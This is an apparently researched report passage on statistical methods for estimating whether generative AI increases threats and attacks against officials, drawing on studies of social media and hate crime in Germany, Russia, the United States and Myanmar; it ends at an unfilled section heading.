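Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, did this for two kinds of online abuse, with ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 as the dividing line. Their model is:

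weekly reports = β₀ + β₁ × (week number) + β₂ × (0 before release, 1 after) + β₃ × (weeks since release)

Here β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the existing trend, β₂ is the immediate jump and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. Reports of malicious internet addresses jumped by 1.12 million a week, or 24 percent, from a fitted level of about 4.6 million. Reports of cryptocurrency scams jumped by 722 a week, or 76 percent, from a fitted level of about 950.

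If ChatGPT caused both jumps, its attributable fraction immediately after release was about 20 percent for the malicious addresses and 43 percent for the scams. Such large immediate effects are hard to believe, because criminals had only just heard of the product and we would expect AI's effect to start small and grow with use. Scam reports did climb faster after the release, by about ten more each week, but reports of malicious addresses leveled off.

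The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release, may also have affected the number of scams and people's readiness to report them. Luu and Samuel found that the jump in scams remained after they controlled for the price of Bitcoin, but the collapse affected more than Bitcoin's price. They acknowledge that a comparison series would help rule out other explanations, but they did not have one.

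Criminal markets also change for reasons unrelated to AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, finds that romance fraudsters were adapting both to AI tools and to the rise of OnlyFans and the agencies that manage its performers. A before-and-after study of romance fraud would mix the effects of AI with those of OnlyFans.

Political shocks can produce even more misleading results. THD's first counts of threats fell by more than half from September to October 2025 because the wave that followed Kirk's murder was ending. OpenAI had released Sora 2, a much-improved video generator, at the end of September, so someone comparing only those two months could wrongly conclude that realistic fake video had reduced threats.

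AI also has too many possible starting dates. Companies release new models every few weeks, so an analyst can always find a release that came just before a spike. Someone who tests 12 dates at the usual 5 percent significance level has about a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²), if the tests are independent. The analyst should therefore choose the date before looking at the counts.

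### Comparing places with more and less AI use

A national shock affects places with heavy and light AI use alike, so researchers can remove much of it by comparing how the two groups changed. This is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in more exposed places) − (change in less exposed places)

It assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed in the same way if their AI use had not differed. These invented counts of threats show why "in the same way" needs a precise definition.

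| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties with heavy AI use | 100 | 130 | +30, or 30% |
| Counties with light AI use | 50 | 65 | +15, or 30% |

If threats would have risen by the same number in both groups of counties without AI, then AI added 15 threats in the heavy-use counties. If they would have risen by the same percentage, AI added none. Several years of earlier data can show which assumption fits better, but many data series on threats don't go back far enough.

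*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this design to study a harm from AI. It followed 1,984 Reddit users who wrote about their own Replika, a companion chatbot, from a year before to a year after each person first posted in a Replika forum. It matched them with people who had similar posting histories but discussed other chatbots, voice assistants or no AI. Relative to the three comparison groups, suicidal language increased by 28 to 52 percent among the Replika users, and expressions of loneliness increased even more.

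Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had followed parallel trends beforehand, and they acknowledge that the method can't fully account for outside shocks such as major news. A greater worry is that whatever led people to join the forum may also have changed their posts. Someone whose partner has just died may start using Replika that week, and their posts would have become darker anyway. Matching on past posts can't account for a crisis that has only just begun. Studies of threats would have the same weakness, because a person may turn to a chatbot after deciding to threaten someone.

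Comparing places avoids some of this self-selection but creates other problems. Counties with heavy AI use probably differ from other counties in age, income or politics, and people in light-use counties use AI too. If half the people in heavy-use counties use chatbots and 40 percent do in light-use counties, and threats rise in proportion to use, the difference in threats between them will be only a fifth of AI's effect in the heavy-use counties. Researchers can multiply the result by five to correct for this, but that also multiplies any errors by five.

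Threats also cross county lines, and a fabricated video can anger people in every county, wherever it was made. Comparing counties cannot reveal an effect that is equal in all of them, however large it is.

Researchers can also compare activities by how much AI can help with them. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses in which students could easily hand work to a chatbot with courses in which they couldn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. This method doesn't require knowing which students used it. A study of threats against officials could compare emailed threats with threats made in person, because an election should increase both, while using AI as a tool should mainly increase emailed threats.

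Comparing the change in emailed threats with the change in threats made in person works only if people don't switch from one medium to the other. If 10 people email threats they would otherwise have shouted at a council meeting, emailed threats rise by 10 and threats in person fall by 10. The difference between those changes is 20, so the comparison would show AI adding 20 threats when it added none.

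### Building a weighted comparison group

When no single place is a good match for the one under study, researchers can use the synthetic control method. They combine several places into a weighted average that follows the studied place's past, and use that average as the counterfactual.

Imagine that Ohio gives every resident free access to an AI assistant at the start of year 4. In the first three years, a mix of 60 percent Iowa and 40 percent Utah matches Ohio's count of threats exactly. (All the counts are invented.)

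| Threats recorded | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 40 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Utah | 70 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| 60% Iowa + 40% Utah | 52 | 58 | 64 | 69 |
| Ohio | 52 | 58 | 64 | 80 |

The mix predicts 69 threats in year 4 and Ohio records 80, so the estimated effect is 11 threats and the attributable fraction is 11/80, or 14 percent.

The estimate assumes that the weighted average of Iowa and Utah would have kept matching Ohio without free AI, and that free AI in Ohio had no effect on the other two states. It measures only the effect of the extra access, since people in Iowa and Utah also have chatbots. A comparison with no chatbots would have to use other countries, but those that Kreitmeir and Raschky list as lacking access to ChatGPT include China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and no weighted average of these would resemble American politics.

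Real counts are also much smaller than the invented ones. THD's 550 events in 2025 average 11 per state. With counts that low, a mix of states that matches one state's history has probably matched a lot of random noise, so it will predict the next year poorly.

### Bans, outages and staggered releases

The most convincing comparisons come from natural experiments, in which something unrelated to threats suddenly changes who can use AI. In 2023 the petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool 11 weeks before it reached Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used the delay to measure the tool's effects by comparing those countries with Australia.

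The tool made the median petition about 54 words longer, a rise of 49 percent, and made petitions more alike. But the petitions were no more likely to attract a comment or ten signatures, and the number of people taking part stayed constant. A synthetic control that added New Zealand and India gave consistent results.

Corpus and colleagues couldn't reliably tell who had used AI, so they estimated the effect of having access to it. They think the tool wrote more than half of the petitions from people who had access. Their results are a useful warning for research on threats, because AI can write much of what people send without increasing the number of people who send it. But a petition takes little effort to write without AI, and a realistic fake video takes far more to make, so AI could have a larger effect on how many people make fake videos.

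Italy's suspension of ChatGPT is the best-known natural experiment with a ban. The country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and the service returned in late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared more than 36,000 software developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They used only the four working days before the ban and the four after it began, because Easter followed soon after. Less experienced developers in Italy became about 10 percent more likely to produce any work in the first two business days without ChatGPT, and the effect then shrank.

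An earlier version of the research, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a sizable but short-lived fall in output. The result changed direction between versions, so four days of data are probably too few. Many Italians also got around the block. The earlier version used a synthetic control to show that use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose after the ban. Rival chatbots also remained available.

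*Beyond Code* (2025) studies the same ban, using France and Portugal as comparisons, and also covers the period after ChatGPT returned. This is a good check because an effect of losing access should reverse when access is restored.

The Italian ban is a weak test of whether AI increases threats. If Italian officials normally reported 50 threats a month and AI was responsible for 10 percent of them, a fully effective ban would have prevented five, but monthly counts of that size vary by about seven through chance alone. The ban also couldn't undo any influence chatbots had already had. If a chatbot had persuaded someone in March to hate a politician, that person would still have hated the politician in April.

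Service outages are shorter but more frequent. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) measures how many seconds of ChatGPT downtime overlapped with students' work on each question to estimate how relying on AI affects learning. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) compares stock trading during 21 full outages with trading at the same times of day on the five previous trading days. Both designs work because students and traders leave records by the minute.

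Threats are much too rare for this. At 550 events a year, THD records about one every 16 hours. If 21 outages lasted three hours each, we would expect about four events during them if AI had no effect and three if AI caused a quarter of threats, a difference too small for any test to detect reliably. THD would also need to record the hour when somebody wrote each threat. Even with that information, an angry person can wait until the service returns or use a different chatbot.

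AI service outages often leave no unaffected region for comparison. OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) describes one in July 2026 that affected users in the United States, Europe, India and Japan on the same day.

### How large would an effect have to be?

Even a well-designed study can miss a real effect if it has too few incidents. A common standard is that a study should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change (80 percent power), while raising a false alarm only 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed. For a comparison of two years, the smallest change that meets this standard is roughly:

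detectable change = 2.8 × √(2 × D / N)

N is the number of events in a normal year, and D is the variance of the counts divided by their mean. The 2.8 is 1.96, for the 5 percent false-alarm rate, plus 0.84, for the 80 percent power. If events are independent, D is 1, and THD's 550 events give 2.8 × √(2 / 550), or 17 percent.

But threats cluster after shocks, so D is larger. It was about 5.6 across THD's first published monthly counts for all of 2025. If the months were independent, yearly totals would have the same D, but theirs is probably higher because a wave of threats can spill into the next month and election years differ from other years. A D of 10 is a reasonable cautious assumption.

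| D | Smallest detectable rise | AI's attributable fraction if it caused the whole rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent events) | 17% | 14% |
| 5.6 (monthly counts in 2025) | 40% | 29% |
| 10 (cautious assumption) | 53% | 35% |

Under the cautious assumption, a comparison of two years would probably miss AI's effect even if AI were responsible for a quarter of all recorded threats against local officials. The formula's result is also slightly too low, because higher counts vary more. Allowing for that raises the 53 percent to about 61 percent.

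Medical researchers make the same mistake when they assume that events are independent. *Temperature-controlled Laminar Airflow (TLA) in symptomatic severe asthma* reexamines a trial whose planners calculated that they needed 222 patients. Asthma attacks clustered, with a variance more than twice what independent attacks would produce, so the trial needed more than 444 patients.

A dataset with more cases doesn't necessarily make a change easier to detect. The Capitol Police record many more cases than THD, but their annual counts typically differed from the 2017 to 2022 trend by about 1,300. A change between two single years would therefore have to exceed 5,000 cases, over half of the 2024 total, to stand out from that variation. Averaging four years of THD data before and four after lowers the cautious limit from 53 percent to about 27 percent, but a longer period also gives other causes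 more time to change.

Comparing places can either raise or lower the limit. If researchers split THD's events equally between heavy-use and light-use areas, each group has only 275 events a year, and the difference between their changes is harder to measure. With the same D, the limit doubles from 53 to 107 percent. But a national shock such as an assassination raises the counts in both groups together, so the comparison removes its effect. If that reduced D from 10 to 2, the limit would be about 48 percent, slightly below the original 53.

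## What did studies of social media and violence establish?

Economists used these methods to study social media years before ChatGPT's release. Their work is the closest precedent for research on AI and violence, because they also had to separate the effects of a fast-spreading technology from the politics of the time. The best studies find that social media increased hate crime mainly where hostility was already strong. Almost all of them measure attacks on refugees or on ethnic and religious minorities, so they provide only indirect evidence about threats to officials.

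### Outages and a moderation law in Germany

Around a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and many Germans attacked them or their housing. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, asked whether Facebook made these attacks more common. They used a list of 3,335 anti-refugee incidents from January 2015 to February 2017, two-thirds of them property damage and 534 of them assaults. As a measure of online hostility, they counted the posts mentioning refugees each week on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. As a measure of local exposure, they counted the page's users in each of 4,466 municipalities. Leaving out the control variables, their model was:

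attacks per refugee = β × (AfD page users per resident × refugee posts that week) + municipality effect + week effect

The municipality effect removes permanent differences between places, and the week effect removes anything that affected the whole country equally. The coefficient β then measures whether attacks rose more in heavy-use municipalities when hostile posts surged. In the 2019 draft, they did. When one municipality had one standard deviation more exposure than another, or about three more page users per 10,000 residents, its additional rise in attacks between a quiet week and a hostile one was about 35 percent of the average rate, with a 95 percent range of roughly 14 to 55 percent.

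This pattern could have arisen without Facebook, since places with many AfD page users may simply have more people who are ready to attack refugees when the news angers them. Müller and Schwarz answered that attacks did not rise in the same way in places with many AfD voters. They also got similar results when they measured exposure by the number of users of Nutella's Facebook page, who have no obvious political leaning. Both measures are rough. The researchers could locate only 39,632 of the 93,806 AfD page users, because the others had not made their location public.

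Outages provide much stronger evidence of causation because they cut off people's access without changing their opinions of refugees. During eight nationwide Facebook outages, attacks no longer rose more in municipalities with heavy Facebook use in weeks when hostility toward refugees was high. Müller and Schwarz also found 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe internet outage in a given week, and the rate of attacks in those cases was 70 percent below average.

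But an internet outage also cuts off news sites and email, and people can still use Facebook on their phones. Müller and Schwarz replied that local activity on the AfD page did fall during outages. They also found that, once they accounted for social media use, outages had no additional effect in areas with high general internet use.

The small number of incidents is a more serious problem. The data contained about one incident for every 149 municipality-weeks, so 313 municipality-weeks would normally contain about two. A 70 percent fall therefore means one or two fewer incidents. To check whether the result was due to chance, Müller and Schwarz generated 500 random sets of 313 outages, and the real set gave a stronger result than 97 percent of them. That makes chance a less likely explanation, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

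The draft abstract of *Fanning the flames of hate* said that outages "fully undo" the link between social media and hate crime, but the abstract of the journal version (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) omits this claim. The published estimate is also smaller. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) reports that one standard deviation more AfD page users was associated with a 10 percent higher probability of an incident in a given week.

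Press coverage was less cautious. The New York Times article *Facebook Fueled Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany, New Research Suggests* called the research "a landmark study that claims to prove" that Facebook makes communities more prone to racial violence. Daily Kos reported that the researchers said in an interview that they believed Facebook had generated 10 percent of all anti-refugee violence in Germany during the period.

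That is an attributable fraction, a different quantity from a 10 percent increase per standard deviation. The two could still agree, because the average municipality was about one standard deviation above having no AfD page users, but only if the effect shrinks linearly as the number of users falls to zero. The estimate also leaves out any effect Facebook had on every municipality equally, because the week effects remove it.

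Researchers later studied a longer-lasting change, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). It became law in October 2017 and, from January 2018, exposed large platforms to fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful content promptly. Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared municipalities with many and few AfD Facebook followers before and after the change. For each additional standard deviation in this measure of exposure, anti-refugee incidents fell by a further 1 percent, with a 95 percent range of about 0.5 to 1.3 percent. The municipalities had followed similar trends before the change.

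Online language also became milder. Jiménez Durán and colleagues used Google software to rate how offensive tweets about refugees were. The average score fell by 5 percent among AfD followers and by 19 percent among the quarter of users who had been most offensive before the law.

The 1 percent figure for incidents may be too low. Most municipalities had no incidents in most quarters, so the researchers analyzed the inverse hyperbolic sine of each count, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but can handle zeros. The law lowered this variable by 0.009 per standard deviation of exposure. That is a fall of about 1 percent in incidents when counts are large, but most of these counts were zero. Relative to the variable's average before the law, 0.12, it is a fall of about 7.5 percent. It would be surprising if a 5 percent drop in offensive language had such a large effect, so the evidence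 that incidents fell is stronger than the evidence of how much they fell.

The slowdown in refugee arrivals in 2016 or Germany's federal election in September 2017 might explain the fall instead. Jiménez Durán and colleagues reply that either event should also have reduced incidents in places with many AfD voters, but incidents there rose relative to other places. They argue that changes in reporting are also unlikely to explain the fall, because the debate over the law should have made victims more willing to come forward, and because assaults, which are hard to fake, fell too.

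The law was a fairly weak form of moderation. *New school speech regulation as a regulatory strategy against hate speech* points out that the law required faster deletion but relied on users to complain and did nothing about recommendation algorithms that promote hateful material. Stricter rules might have had a larger effect.

### Accidents of early adoption

Outages can't show how years of using a platform affect a place. To study that, researchers need a factor that led some places to adopt the platform earlier than others and has no other connection to hate crime. Economists call such a factor an instrumental variable.

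Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, found a natural experiment in the history of VK, Russia's equivalent of Facebook. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006 while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University, and at first people could join only if invited through a student forum. The students then drew in friends and relatives at home. As a result, cities that happened to have sent more students to the university while Durov was there still had more VK users in 2011. Cities that send many students to a leading university may be unusual in other ways, so the researchers controlled for how many students each city had sent a few years earlier and later.

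The study found no consistent average effect of VK on hate crime across 625 cities between 2007 and 2015, although its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. A clear effect appeared only when the analysis accounted for how nationalist each city had been beforehand, measured by the 2003 vote for the nationalist party Rodina. In cities where Rodina had done best, 10 percent more VK users led to 21.7 percent more hate crime, while the effect was close to zero where the party had done worst. The 21.7 percent figure therefore describes the most extreme case, and quoting it as the effect of social media in Russia overstates the result.

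Before VK existed, nationalist cities that later had many users had no such excess of hate crime. This supports the view that VK caused the excess, but the records for those years are incomplete.

VK could also have affected reporting, as mobile phones may have done in Africa, if users drew attention to attacks that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that this should matter most in small cities with few journalists, yet their estimates grew when they excluded small cities. With fewer cities, though, the estimates were no longer statistically significant. They also point out that any effect on reporting should have grown as VK did, whereas the effect they found did not grow and may have shrunk.

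They also surveyed 4,447 people in 2018, using a method that lets respondents hide their answers. Half saw four harmless statements, and the other half saw the same four plus "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities". Everyone said only how many statements they agreed with. The difference between the two averages implied that 38 percent agreed with the extra statement, while 33 percent admitted it when asked directly.

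In cities with 10 percent more VK users, hidden agreement was 9.5 percentage points higher. The true effect is probably much smaller, because at that rate, doubling the number of users would add about 66 points and take the total above 100 percent. The survey also suggests that people in cities with more VK users were more likely to conceal their hostility. If so, a count of openly hostile remarks could miss an increase in hostility.

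Researchers found a similar accident in Twitter's early growth in the United States. The site took off in March 2007 at South by Southwest, a festival in Texas. In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, Müller and Schwarz (2022) identified the home counties of the festival account's followers who had joined Twitter that month. Those counties still had more Twitter users years later. As a control, they used the home counties of followers who had joined before the festival.

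Anti-Muslim hate crimes recorded by the FBI doubled after the 2016 presidential primaries. Müller and Schwarz estimate that the increase was 32 percent larger in counties where Twitter use was one standard deviation higher. Before Donald Trump's campaign, hate crime had followed the same trend in counties with many early Twitter users as in counties with few, so the counties are less likely to have differed in some other important way.

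The simpler comparison, without the festival, gives a much smaller increase. The American Economic Association, which published the study, puts it at 7 percent per year for each standard deviation of Twitter use. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the gap is large. Heavy Twitter use is more common in liberal areas, which could hide part of the effect in the simple comparison. But an instrumental variable can also magnify a small bias if the festival's followers were connected to hate crime in some way the controls missed.

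*A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"* (Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis and got the same 32 percent. This makes a calculation error unlikely but does not test the assumption about the festival, on which the estimate depends.

Many hate crimes never reach the FBI, and some counties have never reported any. Müller and Schwarz cite a national survey in which victims' likelihood of reporting hate crimes did not change significantly around Trump's rise. This makes it less likely that a change in reporting explains the national increase, but reporting could still have changed more in counties with many Twitter users.

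Müller and Schwarz also looked at individual days. Trump tweeted about Muslims more often on days when he played golf, although he did not tweet more overall. They used his golf days as a second instrument and found that tweets about Muslims led to more hate crimes over the following days. Cable news also mentioned Muslims more often, so some of the effect may have come through television. The study cites one official, Ilhan Omar, a Muslim member of Congress who linked Trump's tweets about her to an increase in direct threats on her life.

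Bursztyn and colleagues argue that the German and American findings may provide little evidence about lasting change. Hostile posts could have shifted attacks to particular days, or prompted people who already hated the targets to act, without changing anyone's views. This criticism applies most to the weekly and daily results. It applies less to the festival-based estimate, which covers the whole campaign period and so would not be affected by attacks moving from one day to another.

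### "Chinese virus" and the PEGIDA marches

Trump first used the term "Chinese Virus" on Twitter on March 16, 2020. *Trump's 'Chinese Virus' Tweet Linked to Rise of Anti-Asian Hashtags on Twitter* (Kurtzman, 2021) describes a study of nearly 700,000 tweets in which anti-Asian hashtags rose steeply over the following week. *Reviving the "Yellow Peril" Digitally* (Tu, Jiang and Gong) links the spread of anti-Asian hate on Twitter to his tweets, the economic slowdown and the epidemic itself. Both studies measure what people wrote online.

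*Can Social Media Rhetoric Incite Hate Incidents?* (Cao, Lindo and Zhong, 2022) studied what happened offline, using reports that victims had sent to a center called Stop AAPI Hate. Incidents peaked on March 20, at more than twice the previous day's number. The peak was higher in counties that had voted for Trump in 2016 than in those that had voted for Hillary Clinton, by 4,000 percent according to the abstract.

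That figure is so large because the starting rates were tiny. It is the percentage growth in Trump-supporting counties minus the percentage growth in Clinton-supporting ones. The absolute increase was 58.7 incidents per 100,000 Asian residents larger in Trump-supporting counties, which implies a usual daily rate of only about 1.5. Trump-supporting counties are disproportionately rural, and few Asian Americans live in rural areas. In a county with 1,000 Asian residents, a single report is a rate of 100 per 100,000. The comparison also left out every county with no reported incidents.

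Most of the incidents were not violent. Verbal harassment made up 54 percent and shunning 18 percent. Cao and colleagues found little evidence of an effect on physical assault.

Reporting is a particular concern because the center began collecting data on March 19, the day before the peak. People who had just heard of it may have been most likely to report a very recent incident. Cao and colleagues reply that they used the date of each incident, not the date of the report, and that the center received more reports on March 23 than on March 20. They add that greater awareness of anti-Asian hate should have raised reporting most in liberal areas, but the increase was larger in Trump-supporting areas.

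The epidemic is another possible cause. China Data Lab's *What's in a Virus' Name?* finds that racial animus, measured partly by Google searches for an anti-Asian slur, surged in an area after its first COVID-19 diagnosis. Cao and colleagues controlled for local case numbers, which partly accounts for this. But people's fears did not depend only on nearby cases, and Trump had declared a national emergency three days before the first tweet.

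Even if Trump's words caused the spike, Twitter may not have been essential. Among the counties studied, those that supported Clinton had about six times as many Twitter users as those that supported Trump. News outlets also repeated the phrase widely, and Trump used it at a televised press conference the day before the peak. The study is therefore better evidence about a president's influence than about a platform's.

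*Right-Wing Protest and Hate Crimes* (Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís, 2026) looks at street protest, social media and newspapers together, using 475 Monday marches in Germany by PEGIDA, an anti-Islam movement, and its allies. The organizers usually set the dates weeks ahead, before they could know the weather. Marches on pleasant days drew larger crowds and more coverage in newspapers and on Twitter. They also raised the probability of a hate crime in the same municipality by 8.6 percentage points. Most of the extra crimes took place in the days after the march, and the perpetrators were mainly known extremists acting alone.

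The 8.6 points can't be attributed to Twitter, because good weather also increased attendance and press coverage. Evidence from municipalities with no march is more useful for this question. Hate crime rose in those where Twitter users had previously shared PEGIDA content from the town holding the march, but not detectably in those that were merely nearby or had strong general Twitter connections to the town. A one standard deviation increase in exposure to newspaper articles about PEGIDA marches also raised the probability of a local hate crime by 0.04 percentage points, while the same increase for coverage of counter-protests lowered it by 0.02.

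### Myanmar

The best-known accusation against a social media company concerns Facebook's role in Myanmar, and it rests on a different kind of evidence. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Soldiers, politicians and nationalist monks had spent years spreading hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook, which was the main way most people in Myanmar used the internet.

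In 2018, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. Its investigators had interviewed hundreds of victims and witnesses and examined satellite images, documents and Facebook posts. They did not say how much of the violence Facebook had caused, but called for an independent and thorough examination of how far posts had led to real-world discrimination and violence.

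Facebook commissioned its own review from Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy, which published its findings that November. The consultancy concluded that people had used the platform to incite violence and coordinate harm, and that Facebook had not done enough to prevent this. Facebook accepted that conclusion. The consultancy also warned that changes at Facebook alone could not solve Myanmar's human rights problems.

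This is documentary attribution, in which investigators establish who posted what, how many people it could reach, what the company knew and what it failed to do. Such evidence can show that a company contributed to a crime and shares responsibility for it, even in a single country with no comparison group. Estimating Facebook's effect would instead mean calculating how many fewer people would have died or fled if the platform had been absent or better moderated.

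That number would be very hard to estimate for Myanmar. Facebook spread through most of the country within a few years, as phones became affordable, so there was no similar population without it to compare. Soldiers acting under orders also committed much of the violence. The army had driven more than 200,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 1978 and again in 1991 and 1992, before Facebook existed, so it was capable of mass expulsion without social media. Facebook may still have increased public support for the 2017 campaign or encouraged civilians to join in.

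The closest case to an outage came in July 2014, when a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and riots broke out in the city of Mandalay, killing two people. The authorities imposed a curfew and reportedly also blocked Facebook, and the riots ended. Because the curfew was in force at the same time, nobody can tell how much the block contributed.

### Amplification or national politics?

The statistical studies measure different things, so the sizes of their estimates can't be compared directly.

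| Study | Source of variation | Main estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Germany | Weekly hostility and local use, with outages as a test | 10% higher chance of a weekly incident per standard deviation of exposure | Very few incidents to expect during outages |
| NetzDG, Germany | Local exposure before a moderation law | 1% fewer incidents per standard deviation of exposure | Size depends on how counts are transformed |
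| VK, Russia | Home cities of the founder's fellow students | 21.7% more hate crime per 10% more users in the most nationalist cities | No consistent average effect |
| Twitter, United States | Home counties of early users from a festival | 32% larger rise per standard deviation of use | Much lower estimate without the festival |
| "Chinese virus" tweets | Trump-supporting and Clinton-supporting counties | 58.7 more incidents per 100,000 Asian residents at the peak | Self-reports to a center that had just opened |
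| PEGIDA marches, Germany | Weather on march days | 8.6 points higher chance of a local hate crime | Combines turnout, press and Twitter |

Many researchers think this evidence shows that platforms amplify violence where hostility already exists. VK increased hate crime in nationalist cities, and Twitter had a stronger effect in counties where hate crime was already more common. The PEGIDA marches affected distant places through people who already followed the movement. Writing about Facebook, Müller and Schwarz say they do not believe social media creates attacks "out of thin air".

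Others could reasonably conclude that national trends and elite rhetoric explain most of the violence, because the turning points in Russia, the United States and Germany did not come from changes in social media. Recorded hate crime in Russia fell while VK spread across the country. In the United States, Twitter use had no link to anti-Muslim hate crime until Trump's campaign began. Attacks on refugees in Germany surged after Chancellor Angela Merkel welcomed refugees in a speech in August 2015, and peaked after widely reported sexual assaults in Cologne that New Year's Eve.

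Both readings can be right, because a platform and a political campaign can increase each other's effects. Suppose a region has 10 attacks a year when there is no social media and no politician is campaigning against a minority, and still 10 with social media alone. With a campaign alone there are 12, and with both there are 18. When both are present, removing social media would prevent six attacks, and removing the campaign would prevent eight. Those add up to 14, but there were only eight extra attacks, so there is no single correct way to divide them between the two causes.

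The Integrity Institute's essay *The Rise of Political Violence in the Social Media Era*, by a former member of Meta's civic integrity team, attributes political violence to a combination of partisan hostility, inflammatory politicians, partisan media, political segregation and poorly moderated platforms. This explanation fits the studies well but is hard to test, because almost any outbreak of violence will involve several of the five factors.

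On balance, the studies give good evidence that social media added to hate crime in some places and periods. They give much weaker evidence about how much it changed national totals, because comparisons between places miss any effect that is the same everywhere.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

The most useful lesson for studies of AI is to look for effects where hostility was already high. An analyst who examined only the average Russian city would have found no clear effect of VK. Researchers studying AI and threats could rank counties by how many threats officials received before November 2022. They could then test whether, among equally hostile counties, threats later grew faster in those with heavy AI use than in those with light use. As with release dates, they should choose the measure of hostility before looking at the counts.

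Local exposure is also still worth measuring, but the kind of exposure matters. The number of ChatGPT accounts in a county measures use of the technology for any purpose, as the count of Nutella fans did. The count of AfD page users was closer to the suspected cause. An equivalent for AI might be the number of local people in forums that share fake sexual images of politicians or instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. Such forums are small and their members are often anonymous, so these counts would be less complete than the German ones.

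Researchers will have a harder time finding accidents that gave some places more AI than others. VK and Twitter became more useful as more of a person's friends joined, so a small early lead in one city could last for years. A chatbot works equally well for someone whose friends don't use it. AI has also spread so fast that if chance gave one town an early lead in using ChatGPT, other towns could catch up within months.

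The outage test could in principle be applied to AI, but AI outages are too short and threats too rare for it to detect much. A change in safeguards that lasts for years, as NetzDG did, would be more informative. If one country required chatbots to refuse requests for threatening messages or fake images of officials, researchers could compare heavily and lightly exposed groups before and after the rule took effect. They would first have to check that the rule changed what the chatbots produced, as Jiménez Durán and colleagues did for tweets.

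That check is difficult for chatbots because their conversations are private. Anyone could count the refugee posts on the AfD page and see when hostility surged, but only the company can see chatbot conversations at scale, and two people who ask about the same politician may get different answers. Outside researchers therefore need the company's cooperation or volunteers who share their chat histories, and people who plan to threaten someone are unlikely to volunteer. When people post AI-generated images and videos publicly, researchers can study them with the same methods they use for other posts, provided they can tell which ones AI made.

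The number of perpetrators could help distinguish the effects of chatbots from those of social media. VK's effect was stronger for attacks by several people, and NetzDG's effect on such attacks was twice as large as on attacks by one person, although researchers knew the number of perpetrators in only 9 percent of the German cases. This suggests that social media increases violence partly by helping hostile people find one another. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't introduce anyone to an accomplice, so if chatbots encourage violence, the increase should appear mainly in attacks by people acting alone. That pattern wouldn't prove that chatbots were the cause, because in the PEGIDA study, marches and the publicity around them also led mainly to attacks by lone offenders.

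## Have attackers and harassers used AI, and did it make a difference?

People have used AI in dozens of known attacks and plots, and in an unknown number of threats. For most of the attacks, there is little reason to think AI was necessary. There is stronger reason to think so when somebody fakes a voice or a sexual image, because a convincing fake is hard to make by other means. Nobody has yet shown that AI increased the total number of attacks on officials, or of threats against them.

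### Lists of attacks and plots

Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that tries to disrupt terrorist activity online, keeps a list of publicly known cases in which somebody got practical help from AI with mass violence, terrorism or other violent extremism. Its tracker, described in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), held more than 30 cases by July 2026. They involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

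The tracker covers mass violence whether or not it has a political motive, so it can include a school attack that ACLED would leave out. It might not count a case in which a chatbot only encouraged the attacker, and it would not count an attack on a data center by someone who hates AI but never used it. Nobody has estimated how many of the 70 people killed would have died without AI, so the total doesn't measure how many deaths AI caused.

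Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, use a database of plots and attacks that perpetrators planned with the help of AI. The database excludes groups that used AI only for propaganda, the subject of most earlier research. Perpetrators used AI to learn, picture the attack and refine their plans. Broekaert and Webber describe a notable rise in such incidents in 2025, but comparisons with earlier years also depend on how often investigators looked for chatbot use in those years.

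Other lists have looser rules. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) reports on a collection by the Middle East Media Research Institute that includes the truck attack in New Orleans on January 1, 2025, because the attacker had smart glasses with AI features. He killed 14 people with a rented truck, so adding or removing the attack would change a total of 70 deaths by a fifth.

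*AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, calls AI's causal role "pivotal" on the grounds that chatbots supplied information that facilitated deaths and damage. Software generated this assessment, which doesn't address whether the attackers could have found the information elsewhere.

### Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Pirkkala

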